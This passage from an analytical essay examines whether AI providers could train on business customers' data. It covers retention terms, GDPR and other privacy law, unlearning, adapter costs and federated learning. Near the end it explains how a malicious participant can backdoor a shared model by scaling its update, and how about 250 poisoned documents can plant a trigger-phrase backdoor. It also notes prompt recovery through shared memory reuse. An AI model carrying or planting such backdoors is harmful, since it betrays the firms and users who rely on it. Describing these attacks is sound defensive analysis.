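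Subscribers without an enterprise plan got no such concession. A small wholesaler like Firm A could use Fable under the standard rule and apply for the waiver, but it had no part in the negotiations. If providers later ask for permission to train on business data, they may likewise exempt the largest firms and hold the rest to the standard terms.

Anthropic released EFS as a public beta on November 23, 167 days after the rule took effect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that support for Microsoft's will follow. On some of these services, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself. The 30-day rule remains the default for the Fable and Mythos models.

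| Arrangement | Where the conversations stay | Who or what can examine them | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company for 30 days | Automated systems; approved reviewers if flagged | Default for Fable and Mythos |
| Anthropic's interim ZDR | Nowhere after processing | Automated checks during processing | Temporary, for eligible customers |
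| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account for 30 days | The customer's staff; automated safety systems | Public beta |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff; automated safety systems | Rollout began in September |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Hidden from OpenAI even during processing | Depends on the safety system used with it | Closed test with a small group |

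### What customers gained

Anthropic says EFS gives customers the same privacy as ZDR. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objects that choosing where a mandatory copy is kept is different from having no copy. The objection is correct, because a hacker who broke into Firm A's cloud account could find 30 days of conversations that wouldn't exist under ZDR.

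For pooling, who controls the stored copy matters more. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored data in occasional 15-minute sessions. If the software finds a possible attack, Anthropic gets an alert but can't open the conversations that triggered it. The terms also forbid Anthropic from using the data to train models or classifiers, the smaller systems that detect misuse.

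The design may nevertheless make pooling by agreement easier. A learning system needs a record of past work, and EFS creates one, whereas ZDR would have left none. If Firm A agreed, a training program could in principle read that record and send out changes to the model's weights while the conversations stayed in place. The firm could also use the record to train its own agent, as Nadella recommends. To train on the record without the firm's consent, the provider would have to misuse its access to data that the firm holds under its own keys.

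OpenAI's Private Inference could give customers stronger protection by running the model in an isolated hardware environment that hides prompts and answers from OpenAI during processing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test for a small group of companies on November 25, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI has set no date for a wider launch. A provider can't collect conversations for training if it can't see them, although an agent could still learn for a particular firm inside the isolated environment.

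### Why storage is an imperfect test of training

The 2026 dispute was about storing data to detect misuse, not to train models. Anthropic promised from the start that it wouldn't train on the data, and in September it added that it had never trained on business data without explicit permission and never would. The dispute shows that large customers can change a provider's data terms, but it doesn't directly show whether they would agree to training on their data at some price.

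A bank that won't let Anthropic store its prompts for a month would probably also refuse ordinary training, for which the provider collects the conversations. It is less certain to refuse methods that leave the data in place. Much of the objection in 2026 was about who held the data and which people could read it, so a bank might approve a system that exported only weight updates if its lawyers decided that the updates contained no customer information.

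Anthropic also offered customers no payment for accepting retention, only the model and, it argued, better protection against misuse. Neither the 2023 bans nor the 2026 dispute shows how companies would respond to the subsidies that Patel expects providers to offer for training on difficult work. Regulated firms were prominent in the 2026 negotiations, and a building-materials wholesaler has fewer legal reasons to refuse than they do.

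In both episodes the provider made concessions to its customers. JPMorgan waited about 18 months and got OpenAI's technology without giving up its data for training. The banks that objected to Anthropic's rule waited 84 days for a promise of better terms. This supports Nadella's view that firms will defend their data, but competition also helped them. None had to choose between refusing permanently and handing over their data, because a provider eventually sold them a good model on acceptable terms.

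### If every leading provider set the same condition

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all required a business to permit training on its data before it could use their best models. Firm A would then have to consent or use an older or open model. In the earlier example of the two wholesalers, both shared their data when only contributors received the merged model and no good alternative existed. Firm A would be in the same position unless open models were nearly as good as the best ones.

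Some firms would still refuse because they could not legally agree. In the September announcement, one professional-services customer said EFS would let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. If every provider had insisted on holding the data, that customer would probably not have used AI there. Providers would lose such sales without gaining the data. Less regulated firms might give in.

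Each provider would also be tempted to waive training rights, because if the other two required them, it could win the banks' business by offering a contract without them. Anthropic was worried about competitors winning customers this way. The temptation would be weaker for training than for storage, because storing a bank's prompts mainly helps a provider police misuse, whereas training on them could improve the model it sells to everyone. If that improvement were valuable enough, all the providers might keep requiring training rights without any agreement among them.

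OpenAI and Anthropic have already moved toward similar terms on storage. OpenAI requires customers who combine ZDR with Private Safety Processing to set up storage they control, similar to the arrangement under EFS. It also reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, with written notice. In cases of severe risk, it may keep flagged content and let its staff review it. Large customers appear willing to accept a stored copy and automated scans when they hold the keys, though many previously insisted on ZDR.

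Refusing could also get harder with each release. Anthropic applied the retention rule to two models in June 2026, and by November 9 it had added new versions of Fable and Mythos, bringing the total to six. Firms could still use Anthropic's other models with ZDR, which made refusal tolerable. If a provider attached a training condition to every new model, that option would disappear as the older models retired, and a firm that could easily refuse in the first year might find it much harder in the third.

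## What privacy law allows when a model learns from its users

Firm A can waive its own objections to a provider training on its data, but not the rights of the people named in its ledger. In the European Union, most of those rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any organized use of information about identifiable people. The GDPR doesn't protect Firm A's 4% rebate, because that is a secret between companies.

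### When a provider stops being a processor

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. When Firm A runs its payroll through an AI agent, the firm is the controller, and the agent's provider is its processor and must follow the firm's documented instructions.

Suppose the provider also uses the payroll sessions to improve the model it sells to everyone. Because the provider, not Firm A, chose that purpose, it is a controller for that use under the GDPR. It needs its own legal basis and has to inform the employees and answer their requests. If Firm A never authorized the training, the provider has also broken its duty to follow instructions. The French regulator, CNIL, explained in 2022 that a customer may permit such reuse only in writing, after checking that the new purpose is compatible with the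 original one.

Local learning avoids this change of role if Firm A asks for it and only Firm A benefits. On personal plans, the provider is usually a controller from the start. It can therefore pool users' sessions without a business customer's permission, but it still owes duties to the users.

### Duties that constant learning makes harder

Every controller needs one of six legal bases. Consent is the best known, but AI companies often rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require asking people first. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree on common positions, explained how to assess such claims in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). A company must name a lawful, specific and real interest, and show that no less intrusive method would serve it and that people's rights don't outweigh it.

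The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. A chatbot user has at least had the chance to read the provider's privacy notice, but a warehouse worker whose wage data passes through Firm A's agent may never have heard of the provider.

Purpose limitation means a company can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Firm A collected its employees' bank details to pay them. Using those details to teach its own agent to pay employees correctly is close to that purpose, but using them to improve a product for rival wholesalers is much further from it.

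Data minimization means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. For training on data from websites, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest defining in advance what to collect, filtering out certain categories and replacing real data with synthetic data. The same principle applies to customers' sessions, but it is hard to apply to continual learning. A provider can't know in advance which remark in a long session will be the useful correction, so it has a reason to keep everything.

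People can also object when a company relies on legitimate interest to use their data. A provider that trains once a month has time to remove objectors' sessions before the next run. One that matched Cursor's five-hour cycle would have to hold sessions back for days or weeks to do the same. The delay would greatly slow its learning but only slightly reduce what it could learn.

The EDPB's guidance distinguishes between a model's development, which covers everything before deployment, and its deployment. A model that learns from its users while serving them is in both phases at once. Its provider would need a way to decide which updates require a new legal assessment, and regulators would judge those decisions case by case.

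### The Cologne ruling on Meta

On May 23, 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A German consumer association had applied for an injunction eleven days earlier, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The court accepted legitimate interest as Meta's legal basis, and training began on May 27.

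The law firm Freshfields (2025), which found the ruling convincing, reports that Meta had prepared for this by working with the Irish regulator, adding a right to object and technical measures to de-identify the data, and starting about a year later than planned. The court gave weight to the early announcement and to the notice users had received of their right to object (Mondaq, *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*, 2025).

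The judges were less sure about sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use. For example, a user's post may reveal a friend's illness. The court thought the ban would apply to the friend's data only after a request for removal, but it said it would refer this question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. It had reason to hesitate because the Court of Justice had held in an earlier case, which the EDPB cites, that the ban covers an entire dataset collected in bulk if the dataset includes one sensitive item that can't be separated out and no exception applies.

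The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the court's reasoning important for any company that wants to train on user or customer data. But it would help a provider much less with Firm A's payroll than it helped Meta with public posts. The court relied on the view that the average Facebook user must know that anyone can read a public post or find it through a search engine. Nobody can find Firm A's payroll that way, and the provider can hardly notify the people on it except through the firm. The ruling is also preliminary and doesn't bind other courts.

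### Removing one person from the weights

If an employee asks for erasure, the provider has to delete the relevant sessions. Whether it also has to change the model depends on whether the weights still contain personal data. The EDPB says they can, because information from training can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, through attacks or queries, is insignificant. With continual learning, each update produces new weights, so evidence that an earlier version was anonymous may not apply to the updated model.

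The weights that store a particular fact are hard to find, and they are used for other things too. If one of Firm A's sessions mentions a driver's back operation, changing the weights that store that fact could make the model less accurate about sick pay.

The surest method is to retrain the model without the driver's sessions, but that would take far too much computation to repeat for every request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. A provider that stored what the model learned from each customer in a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, could similarly discard Firm A's adapter and train another on the firm's remaining sessions. Pooling customers' sessions removes this advantage, because the driver's sessions then influence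 weights that serve everyone.

Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues taught models about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove some of them. Because the authors were fictional, the researchers could train a comparison model that had never encountered the ones to be removed. None of the methods they tested made a model behave as though it had never learned about those authors. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models that appeared to have forgotten most of the target material. The models retained 21% of it on average, and 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory.

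Both papers are from 2024, and methods may have improved since. Even with better methods, a commercial provider could show that the model no longer answers questions about the driver, but it couldn't easily show that a cleverer question would also fail, because it has no model that never saw his session to compare against. The provider would also need to record whose data went into which update, and that record is itself personal data.

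Unlawful training doesn't automatically make a model unlawful to use. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, even if the company broke the law to build it. If the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case. Another company that deploys such a model should check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully, so Firm B could face questions about a pooled model even if it never contributed any data.

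Regulators can make a company delete a model as well as fine it. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Losing a small specialist model is damaging, but a provider that had merged what it unlawfully learned from users into its main model every day for a year would lose far more.

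### The EU's plans for AI training

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on November 19, 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* lists several of the changes, including a narrower, "relative" approach to what counts as personal data and a new legal basis for using sensitive data in AI. Another proposed article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

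National governments initially opposed the article on legitimate interest in a compromise text of April 15, 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. Similar wording returned in a draft of May 21, according to Tar and Newman's (2026) *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, adopted it in its negotiating position of October 21.

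Sources disagree about how much this would change. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the text "digital expropriation". It argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's privacy, and that the right to object mentioned in the text already exists. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a smaller change. The GDPR's existing article on legal bases would still govern training, and people could still object. Both accounts suggest that pooling consumers' sessions would become easier to defend.

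The proposal would help much less with business data, because a legal basis for AI training wouldn't release a processor from its customer's instructions or from a contract that forbids training. Noyb nevertheless warns that data European companies process on foreign platforms could flow to the providers. The Council kept the current definition of personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would add an article under which data can be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient who can't realistically identify anyone.

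None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until then.

### A hospital's assistant

Suppose a European hospital uses an assistant that drafts discharge letters from patient notes. Doctors correct the drafts, and the assistant learns to mention a kidney test whenever a patient goes home with a certain painkiller. It also reads the notes of a 34-year-old woman with a hereditary disease that only three people in her region have.

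If the learning stays in the hospital's tenant, it is probably lawful. The provider acts on the hospital's instructions, and the GDPR's ban on using health data has exceptions for medical care and for managing health services. Those exceptions plausibly cover improving the hospital's own letters, though national rules differ. The hospital would still have to assess the risks, tell patients and limit what the assistant learns from. Hospitals must usually keep medical records for years, even if a patient asks for deletion, but that duty wouldn't justify keeping traces of the patient's notes in an adapter, because the hospital could retrain the adapter without those notes.

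Pooling data after anonymization is lawful if the anonymization works. The kidney-test rule relates to no particular patient, so the provider could share it. The woman's notes are much harder to anonymize because her age, region and diagnosis would identify her even without her name. The draft test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) checks whether anyone could single out a person's record, link it to other data about that person or infer something specific about them (Mondaq, *Schrödinger's Data?*, 2026). Data that fails one of these checks could still be found anonymous after further analysis, but Mondaq's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026) concludes that removing names and numbers will rarely be enough.

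The provider's role makes this harder. Under the draft, data can be anonymous for a recipient that can't identify anyone, even if the sender can. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) applies this to clinical trials, where a company may receive coded records without the list that matches codes to patients. But for a processor, the test is whether its customer can identify anyone, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026). If the hospital can still identify the woman, her data is personal for the provider too. This would undermine a common clause in software contracts that lets a supplier use "anonymized" customer data to improve its products. The provider could try to receive the stripped notes as an independent company, but because it also handles the original notes every day, it would have to show that it can't match the two sets. The EDPB took comments on the draft until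 October 30, 2026, and may change it.

Pooling identifiable patient notes is unlawful in most circumstances. Legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban on using health data, so the provider would also need an exception, most obviously each patient's explicit consent, which patients can refuse or withdraw. The Council's proposed exception for sensitive data in AI would probably not help much. In the Commission's version, a company has to try to avoid such data and remove any it finds, which suits web pages that happen to mention a diagnosis better than a collection of patient notes.

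Under a separate EU law, the European Health Data Space regulation, companies will also be able to apply from March 2029 for permits to train algorithms on the health records of patients who have not opted out. The training must take place inside secure computing environments, and companies will be able to take out only results that contain no personal data, so it will again matter whether a model's weights contain any.

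Pooling anonymized notes would be easier for an American hospital. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), an AI provider handling patient records may de-identify them if its contract with the hospital allows it. It can either get an expert to confirm that the risk of identification is very small or remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and addresses below state level. The second method would let the provider keep the woman's age, state and diagnosis unless it actually knew that they identified her. HIPAA doesn't cover de-identified notes. To pool identifiable notes to improve its own product, the provider would generally need patients' authorization.

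### Banks, lawyers and Singapore

Professional secrecy rules can block pooling even where privacy law allows it. Under Swiss banking law, bank staff and their contractors face up to three years in prison for deliberately revealing a client's affairs. The law protects companies as well as people, so it would cover Firm A's credit limit if the firm had an account at a Swiss bank. A customer can release the bank from secrecy, but a provider would need releases from many customers before it could pool the bank's work.

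Lawyers owe each client confidentiality, and disclosure to outsiders can also forfeit legal privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with a lawyer out of court. The American Bar Association advised lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a self-learning AI tool, because the tool might later reveal it to others, including colleagues in the same firm who shouldn't see it. A general clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A law firm might therefore need to separate what its agent learns by client, which tenant separation alone wouldn't do.

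Singapore's privacy law is more permissive than the GDPR. Its business improvement exception lets an organization use personal data it already holds, without consent, to improve its products, if anonymized data wouldn't serve the purpose and a reasonable person would find the use appropriate. In March 2024, Singapore's regulator issued guidelines applying the exception to AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The law also gives people no general right to have their data erased. A chatbot company could therefore pool its own users' sessions with fewer formalities than in Europe, though a provider working for a bank or hospital would probably still need the bank's or hospital's agreement.

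### Prohibition or price

The GDPR effectively forbids providers from pooling identifiable patient notes without consent or a special legal route. For most other work, it allows pooling but makes it more expensive. A provider has to get each customer's authorization, filter sessions, handle objections and test whether the merged weights can be used to identify anyone. If it fails to comply, regulators can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $2.6 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. A provider might still accept that serious risk if pooling were valuable enough and its lawyers thought the anonymization would hold up.

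Privacy law is a stronger obstacle to sudden pooling of lessons from users than to pooling in general. Meta spent about a year on notices and safeguards before it trained on posts that were already public. A provider could do that work before it released a learning upgrade, but it would have to publish its intentions, which would give business customers time to object. It could also start with lessons that identify nobody, such as how to book a rebate, or with customers outside the EU, and release the merged model in Europe later.

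## Whether separate learning can match pooled learning

Contracts and privacy law both restrict learning within one firm less than learning pooled across firms. How much a firm loses by not pooling depends on how capable an AI that learns only from that firm's data can become, and on how much it costs to run.

### Notes, adapters and forks

A firm can store its lessons in notes, in an adapter or in a full weight fork.

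Notes need no training, but long ones take up memory because the model keeps an internal record of every token in its context. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts this record at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If Firm A's agent read 100,000 tokens of notes before every job, they would take up about 7 gigabytes on DeepSeek-V3 and 52 on the Llama model. Retrieving only the one line about rebates would take up almost no memory.

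The usual way to make an adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model as it is. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. Training changes only B and A, which together contain r(d + k) numbers. If W measures 8,192 by 8,192 and the rank is 16, the adapter adds 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 numbers to a matrix that has 67,108,864, or 1/256 as many. The saving comes at the price of flexibility. However long Firm A trains, it has to build the whole change to that matrix out of 16 patterns, each of them one column of B multiplied by one row of A.

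A full weight fork has no such limit, because training can change every weight in the model, but the firm then needs its own copy.

### What a private copy costs to run

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can use them. The fetch takes the same time whether the weights then serve one request or a thousand, so providers process many requests together in a batch. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, works out how large the batch should be. He sets the time for fetching the weights equal to the time for calculating with them, which gives

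batch size = 300 × (total weights ÷ active weights)

The 300 is roughly the number of multiplications a modern chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one weight. The ratio matters because DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model, which divides much of its work among 256 small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. A provider therefore needs more requests to keep every expert busy.

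Patel's figure of "more than 2,400" simultaneous requests is correct but probably low. The 2,400 follows from Pope's assumption that DeepSeek-V3 uses 32 of its 256 experts at a time, or one in eight. But Zhao and colleagues, who built the model, report that each token goes to only 8 of those experts, plus one that every token uses. They also report that 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active. With those figures, the same formula gives about 5,400. Pope would also double or triple the result in practice, because real hardware falls short of the theory.

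Patel estimates that a single user with a private fork might pay 100 times as much for computing or more, and Pope mentions a factor of up to a thousand. The theoretical penalty for one user is a factor of about 300, not the 5,400 that the formula seems to imply, because the formula assumes that the chip fetches every expert. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that one request needs only the 37 billion active weights, and that the number grows as other requests call on other experts.

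Measurements support Patel's order of magnitude. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight H200 chips running DeepSeek-V3 produced 163 tokens a second with two requests at a time and 2,751 with 128. In a much larger installation, the developers of the serving software vLLM report 2,200 tokens a second for each H200, or 17,600 for eight, which is 108 times the rate with two requests. That ratio is rough because the tests used different software and workloads.

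Even when the penalty is large, the total cost can be small. Zhao and colleagues note that a server costing about $10,000 can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. Running nonstop for three years, it would produce about 1.9 billion tokens at a hardware cost of just over $5 per million. If Firm A used it for only two hours a day, that cost would rise above $60 per million. A small firm could perhaps afford that for its most valuable work. However, 20 tokens a second is slow for an agent, and training all 671 billion weights takes far more hardware than running them.

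Adapters avoid most of the penalty because requests from different firms can still share the big matrix, W. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token, the chip calculates Wx for the whole batch and then adds each firm's own small correction, BAx. A batch of 2,400 requests could come from 2,400 firms. The provider could skip the extra step by permanently adding BA into W, but *CaraServe* (2024) points out that every firm would then need its own copy of the model again.

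The extra step takes longer than 1/256 suggests, because the chip has to fetch a different adapter for each firm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRazor* that, in a batch of 256 requests, going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a model with 3 billion weights, and from 35.7 to 80.0 on one with 7 billion. Both times slightly more than doubled, compared with a hundredfold slowdown for a lone fork. Better software should reduce the slowdown from adapters further. In *EpiLoRA* (2026), a single adapter in a batch of 32 tokens lengthened one layer's work by 38% with vLLM's routines tuned for the chip and by 11% with the paper's own routines. Li, Wang and colleagues stop using the adapter partway through an answer, which let them serve up to three times as many requests with an average relative loss of 2.9% in accuracy.

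Memory is a tighter limit for sparse models because each expert normally gets its own adapter. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for rank-64 adapters, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Model size | One adapter | 100 private forks | One shared model and 100 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B (not sparse) | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 14,000 GB | 245 GB |
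| Mixtral 8x7B (8 experts) | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 9,400 GB | 263 GB |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (128 experts) | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 6,000 GB | 678 GB |

Forks need 57 times as much memory as adapters on the Llama model but only about 9 times as much on Qwen3. When too few adapters fit on the chips, requests wait. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters with room for only a small share of them, and the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds to start. Firm A could accept that delay for overnight bookkeeping but not for a telephone agent. One remedy is to keep the adapters on a separate server, which on average let Chen and colleagues handle about three times as many requests within strict time limits. Another is to adapt only the experts used most often, which *HELLoRA* (2026) did to reduce the share of weights it trained from 4.3% to 0.68%.

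Sharing machines can also weaken the separation between tenants. Some systems save memory by reusing their internal record of one customer's prompt when another customer sends a similar one, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit this to recover prompts. A provider can turn off this reuse between tenants, but the system then needs somewhat more memory.

### How much an adapter can hold

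Patel's argument that private learning favors large companies applies only if a firm's knowledge doesn't fit in an adapter and requires full weight updates. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures an adapter's capacity by training it on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each sequence carries exactly 704 bits of information. Random tokens have no patterns that would help predict them, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorized the difference.

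In a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per added weight, compared with 3.95 bits per weight for training the whole model. The rank-16 adapter stored 86% as many bits per weight as the full model. Adapters of equal size stored about 50% more in the layers that process each token separately than in the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other.

The 1.05 GB adapter on Llama3 70B has about 525 million numbers. If each number stored even the low figure of 2 bits, the adapter could hold roughly 130 megabytes. Firm A's rules on rebates and returns would take up a tiny fraction of that. This is a long extrapolation, though Tan and colleagues also found 2.0 to 2.5 bits on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights.

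Memorizing is only part of learning a job. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarizes experiments in which adapters did substantially worse than full training on programming and mathematics but kept more of the model's other skills. Full training changed the weights in ways that an adapter would need 10 to 100 times the usual rank to reproduce. But Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that adapters match full training if they cover enough layers. The two findings may be compatible, since an adapter that is large for one firm's bookkeeping could be far too small for a whole new field.

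Learning new facts can also damage a model's old abilities. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev et al., 2025) found that models did worse on general question-answering tests after learning new facts through an adapter, even with the best mixture of new and familiar material. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then retested it on questions it could already answer. Its score fell by 89% after full training, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with their method, which updates just the few memory slots most specific to the new fact.

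These losses are less serious for an adapter than for a fork, because the firm can restore the original model by switching the adapter off. But an adapter that learns every day can still overwrite what it learned earlier. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) finds that an adapter's capacity grows with its rank but is always finite, and suggests dividing knowledge among many small adapters. Firm A could have one for rebates and another for customers in arrears, and retrain either without changing the other.

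The experiments suggest that a wholesaler's adapter would have room for far more experience than the wholesaler could supply. An adapter can store everything Firm A's accountants teach it and still contain nothing about an unusual freight invoice that only Firm B has received.

### Learning together without handing over the records

Federated learning is an attempt to give each firm the benefit of the others' experience while its records stay at home. McMahan and colleagues at Google set out the standard method in 2017:

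1. A central server sends every participant the same model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for a short time.
3. Each sends back its changed weights, or just the changes.
4. The server averages them, giving more influence to participants with more data, and sends out the result for the next round.

If participant k has n_k examples out of n in total and ends with weights w_k, the new shared weights are

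w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Suppose Firm A trains on 300 sessions and Firm B on 100. If a weight is 0.8 in Firm A's copy and 0.4 in Firm B's, the server sets it to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The server receives each firm's model updates rather than its ledger, but the updates can reveal a lot about the ledger. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed images and sentences from the updates a model computed on them. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some of their training records. When they trained an adapter to imitate the correct answers, it stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. An adapter like that could easily carry Firm A's 4% rebate to the server.

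Secure aggregation hides each firm's contribution from the server. Every pair of firms agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If Firm A's update is 5, Firm B's is 1 and their random number is 37, the server receives 42 and −36. Neither figure alone reveals a firm's update, but they add up to the correct total of 6. With only two participants, each firm could subtract its own update from the total and learn the other's, so the method needs a larger group.

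Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the finished model from retaining details of its training data. To limit this, the participants can cap the size of each update and add random noise to the total, so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a given firm or record was included. The noise makes the model less accurate. The loss may be small with thousands of participants, but with ten the noise can obscure much of what they learned.

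How an agent learns also affects how much it leaks. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter by reinforcement learning, where the model's only feedback was whether its own attempts were right. This adapter stored none of the planted secrets, because the model almost never guessed them and so was never rewarded for them. At equal accuracy on an addition task, it also stored about a third as much information specific to its training examples. A provider could perhaps keep figures such as the 4% in each firm's notes, teach skills by reinforcement learning, and pool only the skills. One experiment with planted digits is not enough evidence to rely on, but this is a more promising way to separate bookkeeping from trade secrets than using a filter to find every secret in a transcript.

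### A trial among drug companies

Ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, tried using federated learning to predict how molecules would behave in laboratory tests, in a project called MELLODDY that ran from 2019 to 2022. Each company trained part of its model jointly with the others and kept the final part private, so rivals could not see which diseases or targets it was working on. Secure aggregation protected the updates to the joint part.

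*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023) reports that all ten companies ended up with better models overall than they had built alone. They drew on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of over 21 million molecules. More data kept improving the models, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The gains were largest in predicting a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and removes it.

Every drug company has to answer these questions about every candidate, much as every wholesaler has to book rebates. The project therefore suggests that rivals will pool lessons about shared problems if they can keep the rest private. It also shows that a system that learns only from one company's data can miss something, even when that company has an enormous archive.

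But MELLODDY took three years, and the companies trained specialized prediction models on measurements they had first put into a common format. An agent's work sessions are much messier. A provider that wanted to pool them within three months would need the participants, security checks and shared software ready beforehand.

### Merging copies that have grown apart

Federated learning averages the copies after each short round of training. Patel's forks might learn separately for months before anyone tries to merge them, which would make averaging much less reliable.

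One cause is interference. If Firm A's training raised a weight by 0.3 and Firm B's lowered it by 0.3, the average change is zero and both firms lose their lesson. Lessons can also fade without any conflict. If only one fork in a hundred has learned to handle a certain freight invoice, averaging reduces its changes to a hundredth of their size. *TIES-Merging* (2023) reduces interference by discarding small changes and then choosing the better-supported direction for each weight. This favors common lessons over rare ones, although rare lessons are among the best reasons to pool.

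Adapters add another problem, because averaging their parts is different from averaging their effects. Each adapter's change to the model is the product of two matrices, B and A. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. If one firm has B = 2 and A = 3, its change is 6. If another has B = 4 and A = 1, its change is 4. The average change is 5, but averaging the parts gives 3 × 2 = 6. The server can avoid this error by multiplying before averaging, but the result no longer fits in a small adapter. Each rank-16 adapter can add 16 to the rank of the average, so 512 of them can produce a full-rank 8,192-by-8,192 matrix.

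Larger models seem to merge better. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight specialized models of up to 64 billion weights each. The largest merged models often did better on unfamiliar tasks than a single model trained on all the specialized models' tasks. This supports Patel's expectation that researchers will solve the problem, but merging eight models trained for the purpose is very different from merging thousands of forks shaped by whatever customers did with them.

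Merging can also spread forgetting. If a fork has lost some of its general ability through many small updates, as Baseten's O'Neill described, merging it passes part of that loss on to everyone. The provider can test each fork and leave out the damaged ones, but testing takes time, and leaving forks out may discard valuable lessons.

Poisoned updates are harder to catch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one participant can plant a hidden behavior in the shared model by enlarging its update. If a malicious firm among a hundred equal participants multiplies its change by 100, averaging divides it by 100, so the full original change goes into everyone's model. Limiting the size of updates helps, but secure aggregation, which protects honest firms' secrets, also stops the server from inspecting a suspicious update.

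A provider can't count on honest data to dilute poisoned data either. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions reported in October 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on over twenty times as much data as the smallest. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, and they planted it during initial training. If something similar holds for learning from customers, adding more honest firms to the pool won't make it safe, while a private adapter would still limit the damage to one firm.

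### When the provider replaces the model underneath

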